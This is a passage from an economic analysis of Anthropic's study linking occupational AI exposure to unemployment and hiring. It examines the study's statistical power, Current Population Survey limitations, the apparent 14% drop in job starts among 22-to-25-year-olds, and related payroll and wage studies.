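Massenkoff and McCrory anticipated the objection to using data from only one platform. They write in a footnote that their measures "can readily incorporate other usage data" and extend to other countries, and that they intend to apply the method in new settings. If another company matched its conversations to O*NET tasks, researchers could add its counts to Claude's, and tasks that people do mainly with other products would no longer score zero.

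Anthropic publishes counts for individual tasks, but the ChatGPT figures available to Steele and Cruz covered only 41 general work activities, such as "getting information", which appear in nearly every job. The occupation scores they calculated from these figures ranged only from 27% to 40%, compared with 5% to 62% for scores from Claude's task-level data. Averaging the two sets of scores included data from a much more popular product, but added little information about how occupations differ.

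Other companies would also have to separate work from personal use and automated from augmentative use, as observed exposure requires. Yin and Ogut point out that a larger sample of Claude users would make the scores more precise but not more representative. Combining data from several platforms would reduce the distortion only if their users differ enough for the errors to partly cancel out.

Massenkoff and McCrory could already run a simpler check, because Bick and colleagues have released their adoption rates for occupations and tasks. These rates could show whether people report using AI in the occupations and tasks that score zero. If many do, those occupations don't belong in the comparison group.

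## The finding of no rise in unemployment, and what the test could miss

Massenkoff and McCrory built their scores to check whether AI is putting people out of work, and in March 2026 they found no clear sign that it was. Unemployment among the most exposed workers had risen slightly relative to workers with zero exposure, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The result rules out large-scale layoffs across the exposed occupations, but not smaller losses or harm to people who never got an exposed job.

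### Why they chose unemployment

Other economists have looked for effects of AI in job postings, payroll records or the mix of occupations. Massenkoff and McCrory prioritized unemployment because it "most directly captures the potential for economic harm". They expect most of the harm AI could do in the labor market to involve a period of higher unemployment, because people who lose their jobs need time to find new ones.

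This reasoning works better for layoffs than for a gradual decline in jobs. If an insurance company stops replacing claims clerks who retire, the department can shrink by half without any clerk becoming unemployed. The people who would have taken those jobs may do other work, stay in school or search for a first job, and the survey cannot connect them with claims processing.

### The comparison and its result

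Massenkoff and McCrory use Current Population Survey (CPS) data from 2016 onward to estimate how much the unemployment gap between the most exposed group and the zero-exposure group has changed since ChatGPT's release.

The data start in 2016, more than six years before the release, which is long enough to show how the two rates normally move. The pandemic pushed the rates far apart, but they have moved largely alike since then. About 3% of the most exposed workers are unemployed, compared with about 4% of all workers.

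To check whether the result depended on how they defined "exposed", Massenkoff and McCrory moved the cutoff for the exposed group from the median worker up to the 95th percentile. At every cutoff, unemployment among exposed workers stayed level or fell relative to other workers. They also ran the test on people aged 22 to 25 alone and again found no clear effect.

The last check used Department of Labor data on unemployment insurance claims instead of the survey. Claims record layoffs directly and don't depend on how someone answers an interviewer. California Policy Lab (2026) is using claims in the same way to track AI-related job loss in California. The claims data showed no clear effect on exposed jobs either. But a graduate who has never held a job generally can't claim benefits, so this check adds little information about the group that the survey already covers worst.

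An earlier study had reached much the same conclusion with other exposure measures. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organization, split occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure to AI. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. (Massenkoff and McCrory used the conversion table from this study to attach their own scores to the survey's occupation codes.)

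Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the test with four more measures. Two of them showed a relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers between 2022–2023 and 2024–2025. The rise was about 0.2 percentage points with the GPT-4 version of the Eloundou ratings, and about 0.3 with a similar measure that also relied on a language model. Eckhardt and Goldschlag reasonably called these differences "really quite small". Both are too small for the Anthropic test to detect.

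### How large a rise would show up

Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their test could detect a relative rise in unemployment of about 1 percentage point, though they call this a ballpark figure that will change as new data arrive. The limit comes from the confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data. The survey covers only around 60,000 households a month, so the measured gap between the groups fluctuates by chance, which can hide a small real change.

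The test could miss a rise large enough to be called "detectable." If an estimate has to reach 1 point to count as significant, a true rise of exactly 1 point would be detected only about half the time, because chance is as likely to push the estimate down as up. The true rise would have to be about 1.4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

Massenkoff and McCrory describe two cases that the test would detect. In the first, every worker in the top 10% by exposure loses their job. These workers make up 40% of the most exposed group (10 ÷ 25), so unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in that group and from 4% to 13% overall. The second case is a "Great Recession for white-collar workers". US unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in the recession of 2007 to 2009, and a similar doubling in the most exposed group would raise its rate from 3% to 6%.

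The US workforce is about 170 million people. The most exposed group is a quarter of that, or about 42.5 million, so each percentage point of unemployment in the group represents about 425,000 people.

| | Rate in the most exposed group | Additional unemployed people | Overall unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate limit of detection | 3% to 4% | 425,000 | 4% to 4.25% |
| "Great Recession for white-collar workers" | 3% to 6% | 1.3 million | 4% to 4.75% |
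| Top 10% of workers by exposure lose their jobs | 3% to 43% | 17 million | 4% to 13% |

The comparison is useful because job losses concentrated in one group can be hard to recognize in the national unemployment rate. If 1.3 million office workers lost their jobs, as in the middle row, the rate in the most exposed group would double, but the national rate would rise by only three-quarters of a percentage point, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary slowdown.

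But the test could also miss large losses, including the loss of every job in some occupations. If all of the roughly 121,200 US computer programmers lost their jobs and stayed unemployed, the unemployment rate in the most exposed group would rise by less than 0.3 percentage points. Customer service lost 130,180 jobs between May 2024 and May 2025, which would have added about 0.3 points even if everyone who had held one were still looking for work. Stanford's economic policy institute suggests that AI may be creating "pockets of disruption" that are hard to see in aggregate data.

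A recent change is also harder to detect than one that began in 2022, because the main estimate averages over the whole period since ChatGPT's release. If unemployment in the exposed group rose by 3 points, but only in the last 6 months of a 36-month period, the average increase would be 0.5 points. The study's chart of the gap over time might show the increase, but each point on the chart comes from far fewer interviews than the average.

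### Test cases, not forecasts

Some coverage treated the white-collar recession as a prediction. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace*, ran under a headline that called such a recession "absolutely possible". Angelo explains that the test would detect a doubling of unemployment and that no such doubling has happened, but he also presents the study as a warning and writes that the recession "absolutely could" happen.

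Massenkoff and McCrory don't estimate how likely either case is. They chose the two cases to show how large a rise in unemployment their method can detect. A white-collar recession may well be possible, and Angelo mentions a Federal Reserve governor who discussed it as one of three scenarios for AI. The study found that such a recession had not begun, but it provides no other evidence for or against the possibility.

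### People the unemployment rate leaves out

The test can't place first-time job seekers in either group. Eckhardt and Goldschlag calculate that these job seekers make up about 10% of the unemployed, or around 700,000 people at an unemployment rate of a little over 4%. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge this gap and look at hiring separately because of it.

Most young adults have had a job, however. According to Eckhardt and Goldschlag, under 1% of workers aged 22 to 27 have never had one. But unemployed workers are grouped by their last job, which for many graduates has little to do with the one they want. Suppose a computer science graduate worked as a bartender in college and now can't find work as a programmer. The survey records the graduate as an unemployed bartender, which puts them in the zero-exposure group. If AI caused the shortage of programming jobs, the graduate's unemployment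 would raise the rate in that comparison group and make exposed workers look better off. Nobody has estimated how common such cases are.

The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work, such as an older accountant who loses a job and retires early. EIG's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* calls the exclusive focus on unemployment the biggest weakness in the argument that AI is hurting young graduates. The same weakness applies to arguments that it isn't.

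Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked whether people in exposed occupations were still in the labor force a year later. The most exposed workers were the least likely to have left, and their exit rate had been roughly flat since 2022. Their moves to less exposed occupations became less common from 2019 onward and remained well below the 2018 level. These results make it unlikely that many displaced workers had left exposed jobs by early 2025 without being counted as unemployed. They don't cover the following year, when AI agents became much more capable, and they can't cover people who never entered an exposed occupation.

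### What comparing two groups can hide

Anything that affects only the comparison group also affects the result of the test. By Eckhardt and Goldschlag's measure, for example, unemployment rose 0.64 points less among the most exposed workers than among the least exposed. AI probably did not protect office workers to that extent. A more likely cause is something that hurt the less exposed workers, such as weaker demand in construction or restaurants. A shock of that size could have hidden an equally large rise in unemployment caused by AI.

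The test can also overstate how much AI raises unemployment among exposed workers. Companies building data centers need electricians and construction workers, so the AI boom may be reducing unemployment in some of the least exposed trades. The gap would then widen even if no office worker lost a job to AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory say they would not attribute a rise in unemployment common to all workers to AI, because many tasks are still unaffected by AI. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reasons similarly in *Class of 2026*. Unemployment has risen over the past three years for young workers both with and without degrees. The institute takes this as a sign that AI is probably not the cause, because young graduates are far more likely than those without degrees to work in exposed occupations.

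The argument is reasonable as long as the effects of AI stay within exposed jobs, but they may spread. Office workers who lose their jobs eat out less often, so cooks and bartenders get less work. Some also apply for kitchen and bar jobs, where they compete with people already looking for that work. If AI added 1 point to unemployment among exposed workers and 0.6 points among other workers, the test would show an effect of 0.4 points and miss most of the increase.

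AI could cause less exposed workers to lose their jobs first. Eckhardt and Goldschlag imagine a company with one highly skilled worker and two less skilled ones. AI does a third of the skilled worker's tasks, so the company gives that worker the duties of a less skilled colleague and dismisses the colleague. Because the person who loses the job is less exposed, the test would register the loss with the wrong sign. To look for this, Eckhardt and Goldschlag checked whether employment was falling in industries with many exposed workers. Employment there had grown steadily since the pandemic, which suggests that such cases were rare or that growth elsewhere in those industries outweighed them.

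### How much of a job must AI cover?

The test assumes that workers with the highest average coverage will be affected first. Massenkoff and McCrory ask whether to expect a change in employment when AI covers just 10% of a job, and they cite three papers that disagree about what matters besides the average.

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb base their 2025 paper on the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the value of a job's output depends on multiplying the quality of its tasks instead of adding them up:

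output = quality of task 1 × quality of task 2 × … × quality of task n

If a job's output is the product of the quality of its tasks, one badly done task lowers the output of the whole job. In a job with three tasks, each done at a quality of 0.9, output is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. If AI raises the first task to 0.99, and the worker uses the time saved to improve the other two to 0.95, output rises to 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.89. The worker is now more valuable to the employer, even though AI does a third of the job. Massenkoff and McCrory say that employment effects in such a model might appear only when AI has reached every task to some degree.

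If this model describes most jobs, unemployment should not have risen yet, and the finding that it hasn't is little evidence of what will happen once AI reaches the last tasks. McCrory has since pointed out that there is no occupation in O*NET for which Claude handles every task. Under the strictest version of the model, then, no workers should be losing jobs to AI yet.

Menaka Hampole and colleagues argued in 2025 that higher average exposure reduces demand for workers, but that this effect weakens when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. For example, a job would score 40% if Claude assisted with tasks that take up 80% of the time, each scoring 0.5, or if it fully automated tasks that take up 40% of the time and did nothing else. The worker in the second job could do more of the untouched 60%, while the worker in the first would have only 20% untouched. The unemployment test treats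 the two jobs alike, so it could dilute a real effect on one kind of job by averaging it with the other.

David Autor and Neil Thompson, also in 2025, emphasized how much expertise the remaining tasks require. If AI takes over the simple parts of a job, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people can do it and those who can may earn more. If AI takes over the difficult parts, more people can do the job, so pay may fall while employment stays steady or even grows. A technical support worker who only has to read out an AI's diagnosis might keep the job at a lower wage, which an unemployment test would not detect.

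Massenkoff and McCrory chose average exposure because it is simple and they mainly care about large effects. Their check with different cutoffs partly addresses the theoretical objections, since even the most exposed 5% of workers showed no rise in unemployment. However, every cutoff ranks workers by the same average, so the check can't show whether coverage is concentrated in a few tasks or spread across many, or whether the remaining tasks are hard or easy. Outsiders could use the published task scores to sort occupations by the share of their tasks with any coverage and rerun the test. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that an absolute exposure threshold may work better than a cutoff at the top quarter of workers if AI improves quickly, because many workers below that cutoff could then have high coverage too.

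### Later evidence on unemployment

McCrory repeated the comparison in July 2026 with newer government data. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that McCrory found unemployment had not worsened for people in jobs where Claude automates many of the tasks, compared with people in less exposed jobs. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2% in June, and there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people.

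Lichtenberg argues that if companies were already replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts at the pace Anthropic's chief executive has described, the data should show some divergence. This holds for people who lost such jobs but not for graduates who were never hired, because the survey would not record them as unemployed consultants or lawyers. The update extends the original result by several months but could miss the same effects.

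Massenkoff and McCrory report that Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab ran a different kind of test in October 2025. Gimbel's team used the CPS to track changes in the mix of occupations, on the theory that any important restructuring by AI would alter it, and found the changes so far unremarkable. This test doesn't use exposure scores, so errors in the 2023 ratings or in Claude's data can't affect it. It also counts people in the jobs they hold now rather than the ones they lost. But it could miss large changes in small occupations. Computer programmers are less than 0.1% of the workforce, so even their complete disappearance would barely change the mix. The test also can't detect lower pay.

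The most useful later study concerns recent graduates, the group that the Anthropic test covers worst. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer enrolled in school. Because this definition uses age and education instead of previous occupation, it includes graduates who have never worked and computer science graduates who used to tend bar.

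Fairlie and Wu, both at UCLA, looked at June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. They compared these months with earlier summers because unemployment among young graduates is nearly 2 percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so a comparison with the previous winter would have shown a misleading jump. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports a rate of 7.3% in summer 2026, up from 6.3% in 2022 but below the 7.8% of 2024. Whether unemployment appears to have risen or fallen therefore depends on the baseline year. Fairlie and Wu used all four earlier summers because economists disagree about when AI became common enough to matter.

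They also counted graduates who say they want a job but are not actively looking, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including this group raises the unemployment rate by nearly 2 points, to around 9%, but the expanded rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either. Unemployment among recent graduates also did not rise significantly relative to graduates aged 30 to 49 or to people of their own age without degrees.

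These results make it less likely that the Anthropic study missed a large rise in graduate unemployment, but they don't rule it out. Graduates who responded to a poor job market by enrolling in further study drop out of the sample, and others may have taken jobs that don't require a degree. TechSpot notes that companies could also cut entry-level hiring in an exposed field without raising unemployment, if the people they would have hired find work elsewhere. Fairlie and Wu call their analysis descriptive rather than strong evidence about cause and effect. They found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is more widely available, a pattern that may have little to do with AI.

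### Lower pay instead of lost jobs

None of these tests can detect workers who keep their jobs but earn less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (July 2026), Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok, economists at the asset manager Apollo, reported that this was already happening. They used Anthropic's observed exposure scores and a government survey of employers to follow real wages in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They classed the 11 occupations with scores of at least 50% as highly exposed and compared them with the rest, which included software developers, who score 29%.

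Their method is also difference-in-differences:

log of real wage = occupation effect + year effect + β × (exposure × period from 2023 onward)

Here β is the estimated effect of AI and is unrelated to the theoretical ratings. The occupation effect accounts for permanent differences in pay between jobs, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect every job, such as inflation. Edlich and Slok estimated that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in exposed occupations than in other occupations after 2022. They estimated the annual loss at $28 billion across 5.8 million workers.

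AI could plausibly affect pay without causing layoffs. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) suggests that executives' constant talk of replacing people with AI could make workers afraid to ask for raises or change employers. AI could then hold down wages even in jobs where companies barely use it. An effect on pay without layoffs would also fit Autor and Thompson's case in which AI takes over the difficult parts of a job.

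However, the 6.7% figure depends heavily on the cutoff for high exposure. When Edlich and Slok lowered the cutoff to 40%, which makes the exposed group about three times as large, the effect shrank to 1.9%. When they raised it to 60%, which leaves seven occupations, the effect was 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. The main result is more than three times as large as either alternative, although they write that it "sits between these estimates." The strictest definition also gives the smallest effect, which contradicts their claim that stricter definitions capture a more intensely affected group.

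Edlich and Slok also give a separate estimate for blue-collar workers, which should be impossible to calculate because none of the 11 exposed occupations is blue-collar. They may have used the exposure score itself in these regressions instead of a yes-or-no category. If they did the same for the main result, 6.7% would be the predicted difference between a job with no coverage and one with complete coverage. The 11 occupations score about 47 points higher than the others on average, so the difference between the two groups would be closer to 3%.

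The wage changes listed in their appendix are smaller still. From 2022 to 2024, average real pay fell by about 0.9% across the 11 occupations and rose by about 0.4% across all 321, a gap of 1.3 points. The regression compares average pay in 2015–2022 with average pay in 2023–2025, so if wages in exposed jobs began to fall behind before ChatGPT, it would count part of that decline as an effect of AI. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the pandemic's aftermath may have affected their results. Axios adds that data center construction may be raising wages for electricians and builders, which would widen the gap without lowering anyone's pay.

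The paper's most striking number, a 24.3% decline in service occupations, deserves even less weight. Medical transcription is the only one of the 11 exposed occupations in this group, and Edlich and Slok themselves advise caution about the small sample.

Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment, but their estimate is very imprecise, so it offers little independent support for Massenkoff and McCrory. They estimate a fall of about 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. The data are therefore compatible with heavy job losses as well as with growth.

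## The fall in hiring of workers aged 22 to 25

Massenkoff and McCrory found only one sign of possible harm, which was in hiring. Since 2024, people aged 22 to 25 have been starting fewer jobs in the most exposed occupations, while their rate of starting jobs in zero-exposure occupations has barely changed. The estimate is imprecise, and the survey behind it records job changes less reliably than unemployment.

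### Why they looked at hiring

The unemployment test can miss people who never get a job in an exposed occupation. Unemployment among the young could therefore stay flat, as it did in this study, while exposed occupations hire fewer of them. For this reason, Massenkoff and McCrory measured hiring directly.

The age range of 22 to 25 comes from the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues. Counting job starts classifies people by their new job instead of their last one, so a computer science graduate whose last job was bartending counts as a start in an exposed occupation when hired as a programmer.

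### How the survey records a job start

The CPS is mainly a monthly snapshot, but it follows each household long enough to show short-term changes. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey*, a 2018 description of the survey's design, interviewers contact an address for four months in a row, stop for eight months, and then return for four more. About 75% of the sample in any month was also interviewed the month before. Someone who stays at the address throughout gives eight interviews, which make six pairs of consecutive months.

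Massenkoff and McCrory compare each worker's answers in consecutive months and count a job start whenever a new job appears. They then calculate the percentage of young workers who started a job in the most exposed occupations and the percentage who started one in zero-exposure occupations. If 1,000 young workers answer in both March and April, and 20 of them have new jobs in the most exposed occupations in April while another 20 have new jobs in zero-exposure occupations, both rates are 2%. A start in an occupation between the two groups counts toward neither rate.

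They call the result a job-finding rate, but economists usually use that term for the share of unemployed people who find work in a month. Their measure is different and appears to include people who move straight from one employer to another, since the research they cite on errors in the data is about those moves.

### A half-point fall and a 14% average

Apart from large swings in 2020 and 2021, the rates at which workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed and zero-exposure occupations moved together until 2024, when they visibly separated. The rate stayed at about 2% a month in zero-exposure occupations but fell by about half a percentage point in the most exposed ones. Anthropic estimates an average drop of 14% in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2022.

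The two figures look inconsistent, because half a point off a rate of around 2% would be a fall of about 25%. But the half point describes how far the rate had dropped after the two lines separated, while the 14% also averages in 2023, when little had happened. Suppose the exposed rate was 2.0% in 2022 and 2023, 1.65% in 2024 and 1.5% in 2025. (These rates are invented.) The average for the last three years is then

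(2.0 + 1.65 + 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1.72%,

which is 14% below 2.0%, even though the rate ended up 25% lower. If the fall is real and lasts, the average will therefore keep growing as new months replace the influence of 2023, without any further decline in hiring.

Massenkoff and McCrory corrected the chart of these rates on March 8, 2026, because the labels for the two groups were swapped. For three days the chart had appeared to show young people losing access to jobs in kitchens and bars while office hiring held steady, the opposite of what the text reported. The correction mentions only the labels. Copies of the chart saved before the correction still have the wrong labels.

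### What "just barely" significant means

Massenkoff and McCrory describe the 14% drop as "just barely statistically significant". By the usual convention, this means that if hiring had not really changed, chance would produce a difference at least this large just under 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that hiring fell, because that probability also depends on how plausible a fall was before anyone looked at the data.

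The size of the drop is also very uncertain. The estimate is close to the threshold for statistical significance, so its margin of error is about as large as the estimate itself, and the 95% confidence interval must run from roughly no change to a fall of about 28%. Estimates like this also tend to be too large. If the true fall were 7%, a test with the same margin of error would detect it only about one time in six, and the estimate would then always be at least 14%, double the true fall.

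The margin is wide because few young people start a job in any given month. The survey covers about 105,000 people aged 16 and over, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If 6% of them are between 22 and 25, that is 6,300 people, of whom at most about 4,700 were also in the sample a month earlier. A rate of 2% then represents about 95 job starts, and a half-point fall is about 24 fewer. Chance typically moves a count of 95 by about 10 in either direction, and the gap between two such counts by about 14. A single bad month is therefore very weak evidence, and only the average over several years can show a change of this size.

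Massenkoff and McCrory report in one sentence, without a figure, that they found no such decrease among workers over 25. This makes a general collapse of hiring in exposed occupations unlikely. It is weaker evidence that young workers fared differently from older ones, which would need to be tested directly, because two results can be statistically compatible even when only one is significant. For example, if the rate fell by 14% for young workers and 3% for older ones, with margins of error of 14 and 6 points, the 11-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points and would not be significant.

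### Where the missing recruits may have gone

Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that young people who were not hired may be staying in their existing jobs, taking different ones or returning to school, so a fall in job starts does not necessarily mean that they are unemployed.

The possibility that young workers are staying in their current jobs deserves the most attention, because so many job starts are by people who already have work. The Philadelphia Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that moves between employers are about as common as moves into work from unemployment and from outside the labor force combined. If the same is true of young people in exposed occupations, a 28% drop in job switching would lower total starts by 14% even if just as many newcomers were hired. Employment in those occupations might not fall at all, since each person who doesn't switch also doesn't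 leave a job. Young people probably include a larger share of newcomers than the workforce as a whole, in which case switching would have to drop by more than 28% to explain the 14% fall.

A junior analyst who can't find a better position keeps a salary but may lose several years of raises. Fujita, Moscarini and Postel-Vinay (2021), in *Measuring Employer-to-Employer Reallocation*, describe direct moves between employers as a major source of earnings growth over a working life. Massenkoff and McCrory could distinguish a fall in job changes from a fall in hiring of people without jobs by splitting job starts according to whether the person was employed the month before.

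The survey offers a partial check on whether people who missed out on exposed jobs took different ones. If they had all gone into zero-exposure occupations, such as restaurant or garage work, the rate of job starts in those occupations should have risen from 2% to about 2.5%. It stayed flat, so any large shift must have been into the occupations in between, which the chart leaves out. The flat rate also rules out a form of double counting, in which each person who moved from an exposed job to a zero-exposure one would have lowered one rate and raised the other, making the gap exaggerate the loss.

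Returning to school is harder to judge from job starts alone. The data don't distinguish young people who enroll in a master's program because no one is hiring from those who always planned to enroll. The survey does ask about enrollment, so researchers could at least check whether it rose among people who would normally have entered exposed occupations.

### Job changes the survey gets wrong

Massenkoff and McCrory also warn that surveys may measure job transitions less accurately. Fujita and colleagues explain the problem in the CPS. Interviewers name the employer each working person had a month earlier and ask whether the person still works there, but they often get no answer. One member of the household usually responds for everyone, and since 2008 the person who gives the first interview has been able to stop interviewers from sharing those answers with anyone else at the address. If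 that person does not allow this and someone else responds the next month, interviewers can't ask the question. This could easily affect people in their early twenties who live with parents or roommates.

Nearly 10% of the people who should answer this question do not, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *What the Resurgence in Employer-to-Employer Transitions Tells Us about Today’s Labor Market*. That is a lot when only about 2% of workers change employers in a month. Fujita and colleagues point out that if 1% of answers were missing and all of those people had changed jobs, the true rate would be 3% instead of 2%. They also show that people whose answers are missing are more likely than others to have changed jobs, so ignoring them makes the rate too low.

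The survey also misses the job start when a graduate leaves home to work in another city, because it follows addresses instead of people. Fujita and colleagues find that the resulting bias is negligible for workers in general, because most people move for reasons unrelated to work. They did not test it separately for people aged 22 to 25.

Even when the survey records a new job, it may list the wrong occupation. The survey carries over the previous month's occupation code for people who keep the same employer and duties, but when someone changes employer, coders assign a new code without looking at the old one. In a small validation study that Fujita and colleagues cite, coders working this way chose the wrong occupation about half the time. Many of these mistakes don't matter here, because the job stays in the most exposed group, as when a programmer is coded as a software tester.

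Random coding errors would tend to hide a fall in hiring rather than create one. Suppose starts in exposed jobs drop from 2% to 1.5%, starts in unexposed jobs stay at 2%, and coders put a tenth of each kind in the other group. The measured rates would be

- exposed: (0.9 × 1.5) + (0.1 × 2.0) = 1.55%
- unexposed: (0.9 × 2.0) + (0.1 × 1.5) = 1.95%

and the gap would be 0.4 points instead of 0.5. Missing answers don't produce a false trend either, provided that they affect both groups equally and remain about as common over time. The big increase that Fujita and colleagues documented came between 2007 and 2009, long before the two rates separated. To explain a divergence in 2024, the errors would have had to grow around then, and mainly among young people entering exposed jobs. Nobody has shown that they did.

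The CPS also has no data for October 2025 because the government did not collect any during the federal shutdown, according to *UH_SAMEJOB_B1*, a page from IPUMS CPS, an archive of the survey. Researchers therefore cannot compare September with October or October with November, so a monthly series of job starts is missing two points.

### Is 2022 a fair baseline?

Employers hired at an unusually high rate in 2022 as the economy recovered from the pandemic, so a return to normal would look like a decline. *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI* quotes a caveat from the Stanford payroll study that companies may have hired too many highly exposed workers after the pandemic. This matters because comparing more and less exposed occupations would cancel out only a boom that was equal across them.

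If the normal rate for exposed jobs in the earlier invented example was 1.85%, and 2022 was a peak at 2.0%, the later average of 1.72% would be 14% below the peak but only 7% below normal. With the same margin of error, a 7% fall would not be significant.

This assumes that the later years are compared with 2022. Massenkoff and McCrory's wording could also mean that they estimated the change against a longer period and used the 2022 rate only to convert percentage points into a percentage. In that case, a high rate in 2022 would make the drop look slightly smaller, since 0.28 points is 14% of 2.0 but 15% of 1.85.

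Using a single baseline year also makes the estimate noisier. If each month is equally noisy, the variance of the difference between a 12-month average and the average of the following 36 months is proportional to 1/12 + 1/36, and the 12 baseline months contribute three-quarters of it. Extending the data past 2025 would therefore add little precision, but including 2018 and 2019 in the baseline would add a lot and would also show whether 2022 was abnormal. Fairlie and Wu took a similar precaution by comparing graduate unemployment in 2026 with four earlier summers.

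Two features of the result suggest that the 2022 baseline does not fully explain it. If 2022 had just been a peak, the exposed rate should have dropped in 2023, but the exposed and comparison rates diverged only in 2024. A boom in office hiring should also have raised the 2022 rate for workers over 25, but their rate did not fall afterward. Neither point is conclusive, because companies that had overhired might have taken a year to cut recruitment and might have cut entry-level positions first.

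### One positive result among several tests

Massenkoff and McCrory examined unemployment in the most exposed group, then with other cutoffs, among the young, and in insurance claims. They also examined hiring of the young and of everyone older. Only the hiring of young workers showed a significant change for the worse. The more tests researchers run, the likelier it is that one of them will be significant by chance. With six independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the probability of at least one false alarm is

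1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%.

The true figure for this study is lower because several of the tests use the same people, so their results tend to agree. A common correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that would require a probability below 0.8%, which a barely significant result would miss by a wide margin.

That correction would be too harsh. It suits a search through many groups and outcomes, where any of them could turn up something by chance. Massenkoff and McCrory had a specific reason to expect a fall in hiring at ages 22 to 25. They used the age range in which Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had already reported one from different data, instead of trying several ranges and choosing the one with the strongest result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) has since reported that the shortfall in its payroll data widened through June 2026. The survey result is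 weak evidence by itself, but it is more believable than it would be if no one had reported the pattern before.

New survey data test the result better than any correction could, because the authors chose the measure before those data existed. In July 2026, Lichtenberg reported that McCrory said hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened over the past year. The article gives no updated estimate or margin of error, so it doesn't show whether the 14% drop has grown or become more certain.

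## Whether AI explains the weaker hiring of young workers

The 14% fall in young people's job starts is based on fewer than a hundred recorded starts a month, too few to identify a cause. Payroll records covering millions of workers show more clearly that young people's employment has weakened in exposed occupations, but the reason is disputed. Office jobs rank high on nearly every measure of AI exposure, but employers also hired heavily for them after the pandemic, let many of the staff work from home, and cut back as interest rates rose. AI probably accounts for part of the decline, mainly the later part, but nobody has isolated its share.

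### The Stanford payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Its August 2026 version covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month through June 2026, all at companies that used the payroll firm ADP for the whole period. The researchers rank occupations by the 2023 theoretical ratings and divide them into fifths.

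Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be had it kept pace:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19.

The same calculation gave 15% with data to July 2025, so the gap has widened. The gap is relative to less exposed jobs, and about half of it comes from growth in those jobs. Total employment of the age group fell by only 1.9%. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no comparable gap for experienced workers. Base pay has hardly diverged either, although ADP's salary figures leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

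### Fewer hires or more departures?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to hiring. Employees have been leaving their jobs less often since 2022, and among young workers the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. Layoffs would have made the drop smaller in the highly exposed occupations. Hiring rates in the two groups did diverge after 2022.

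The evidence from government records is less definite. Meng and Chen compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44 using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census Bureau series that counts employment, hires and departures by industry and state. Hiring accounts for about a fifth of the net relative loss of young workers in exposed industries if very short jobs are included, and about three-fifths if they are left out. Someone who starts in April and leaves in May counts as both a hire and a departure under the first measure, but as neither under the second, which counts only hires still on the payroll at the end of the quarter.

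Fewer young people are both joining exposed industries and staying in them, but these records can't confirm that the loss comes mainly from weaker hiring. They also can't distinguish a graduate who never got a first job from a 24-year-old who left one, and the net loss is the same in both cases.

### The link with automated use

If AI is replacing young workers, the losses should be largest where people hand whole tasks to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using the Anthropic Economic Index, in a regression that included automated use, augmentative use and overall use. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and about 1 point or less for workers over 40. Augmentative use had no significant association with young workers' employment and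 a small positive one for workers over 40.

This result supports Massenkoff and McCrory's decision to give automated use more weight in observed exposure. It is also hard to explain without AI, since there is no obvious reason why a rise in interest rates would particularly affect occupations in which people let Claude finish the work. But the payroll test and observed exposure both depend on records of Claude use, so platform selection could distort them. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the CPS, but it was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends.

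Differences between states also suggest that AI contributed. In the states where people use Claude most relative to the size of the workforce, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19%, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But states with heavy Claude use may have more technology companies, which had other reasons to stop hiring.

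### Slower job finding where employers adopt AI

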